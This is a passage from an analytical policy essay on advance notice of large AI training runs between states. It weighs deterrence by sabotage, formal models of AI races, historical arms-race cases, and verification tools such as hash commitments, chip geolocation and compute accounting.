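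Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects and want to build a stable system around the threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call this system "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, rivals would respond with covert sabotage, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected this response. To make the system more stable, they recommend building large data centres in remote places, being more open about them and allowing inspections that protect confidential information.

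Under such a system, a notice that a busy new cluster was training an ordinary commercial model could prevent a mistaken attack, but a notice of an unusually large run could provoke one and reveal the site's location.

Critics doubt that governments could see enough for the threat to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would have more trouble tracking each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether rivals would recognise the critical threshold before someone crossed it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not stop a project. Notices would give governments some of the visibility they lack, but a FLOP figure would not show whether a model was close to a red line.

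Better security could also make deterrence more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the largest projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought their survival was at stake, so governments should try to make the situation more stable.

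If they are right about that, governments have a strong reason to withhold the exact site. A recipient can prepare for a new model without knowing where it will be trained, and the site is what an attacker needs most from the notice.

### When knowledge of a rival makes a race more dangerous

A notice could also do harm if the recipient responded by cutting corners on safety, even without any theft or sabotage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the best performance always wins, and its level of safety is the chance that it avoids a disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing to its rival.

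For two teams, the results are simple. If they know each other's capability, the leader's safety is

lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, the winner's safety is

its own capability ÷ (1 + enmity), with the same maximum.

The table applies these formulas to a leader with a capability of 1.0 and an enmity of 0.9.

| Rival's capability | Risk of disaster if they know each other's capability | Risk if each knows only its own |
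|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 47% |

A leader who sees a rival close behind takes far more risk, while one who sees that the rival is far behind can be careful. A leader who knows nothing about the rival takes a level of risk in between. Armstrong and colleagues stress that information creates danger when enmity is high, but the table also includes cases where information helps.

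Their model leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it through a number they call decisiveness, *m*:

chance that the first state wins = e^(*m* × *p*₁) ÷ (e^(*m* × *p*₁) + e^(*m* × *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two states' performance. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 88 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

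In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, knowing the rival's capability increases the risk when *m* is above about 6 and reduces it when *m* is lower. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, so even close rivals take more care.

It is hard to say which side of that line AI is on. If a slightly larger training run reliably produced the winning model, notice of one could dangerously speed up the race. Anthropic's disclosure that some of its models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that computation alone does not determine who leads. But that also makes a FLOP notice a poor guide to who is ahead, and a government could easily misread it.

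Both models make the strong assumptions that capability stays fixed during the race, each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit, and a disaster hurts everyone equally. In the models, states know either everything or nothing about a rival's capability, whereas a notice would give them a vague hint. They also cannot negotiate once they learn where they stand, though many supporters of notice hope that states would do so. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies a race in which the gap between rivals can change. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, a large gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A bitter rival might therefore react badly to learning that it was far behind.

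The historical evidence is also mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the late 1950s, when Khrushchev boasted about missile production and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. An honest Soviet count might have prevented some of the panic. But the United States kept building after it learned it was well ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Sputnik is a clearer example of disclosure speeding up a race. The Soviet Union revealed its progress by launching the satellite in 1957, and the United States sped up its own programme.

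### When surprise costs more than disclosure

Secrecy also carries a risk, because a government that knows little about a rival may prepare for the worst. A sender should therefore compare what a notice gives away with the trouble it prevents. Suppose notices reduced the chance that a rival would start a crash programme from 10 to 6 per cent, and such a programme would cost the sender 200 billion dollars in extra spending and lost security. The notices would save the sender 8 billion dollars on average. If the information they gave away cost the sender more than that, the sender should stay silent unless the rival's own notices were worth the difference.

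Nobody has reliable figures for this calculation, but it shows what the two governments would have to believe. Daley thinks mutual warning is plausible if both expect to keep developing AI, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from emergency responses to surprise would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A country that thinks the lead may change hands has a reason to want warning even while it is ahead. If the leader believes a few more months will bring permanent dominance, it will refuse, however well designed the notice is.

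OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their loss figures, so the leading companies seem willing to reveal something about how fast they are progressing. But the two companies decided what to publish and when, and the figures do not show which building a model is being trained in.

### Ways to reveal less

Giving compute in broad bands is the easiest protection, but other details can undo it. Suppose a notice gives a band of 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a length of 45 days and the name of a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations a second. A rival who assumes that the chips run at 30 to 50 per cent of their peak can narrow the total to 1.2 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The sender could prevent this by naming only the country and giving a broad range for the length.

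It could also send the sensitive details later. For example, it could send the FLOP band and start window 30 days before the run, and the exact site after training ends. The recipient would still get advance warning but could not check the site during the run.

A cryptographic commitment could stop the sender from changing the details of a notice before disclosing them. The sender adds a long random number to the full notice and puts both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It sends only the fingerprint before the run, then sends the full notice and the random number afterwards. The recipient repeats the calculation, and if the fingerprints match, the sender has not altered the notice. The random number prevents the recipient from working out the details early by trying every likely site and date until one matches. This method is available today, but it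 proves only that the sender wrote the details in advance, not that they were true.

A trusted third party could receive the full notice and pass on only the band and dates. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides would have to believe the third party would report violations and keep secrets. The United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, so a government has reason to doubt that its secrets would be kept. Daley's joint secretariat would face the same suspicion.

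Cryptographic proofs might eventually reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true, such as that a run stayed within its declared band, without revealing the information behind it. But the proof is only as reliable as the measurements that go into it. The chip-based systems that could supply those measurements are not ready, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted chip suppliers among the unsolved security problems.

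A chip could also prove its rough location without identifying the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a system in which servers around the world send a signal to a chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. That could confirm that the chip is in the country named in a notice. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies could reply from somewhere else.

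Scher and Thiergart also propose compute accounting, which could help show that a data centre's operator has not hidden a large run. The operator records what its chips do, and inspectors check parts of the record by repeating the work on computers that both sides trust. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 66 million, the other 6 million would allow about 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, far too little for a run of 10^26. A dozen data centres with the same gap could together hide a run of that size, so the accounts would have to cover many sites.
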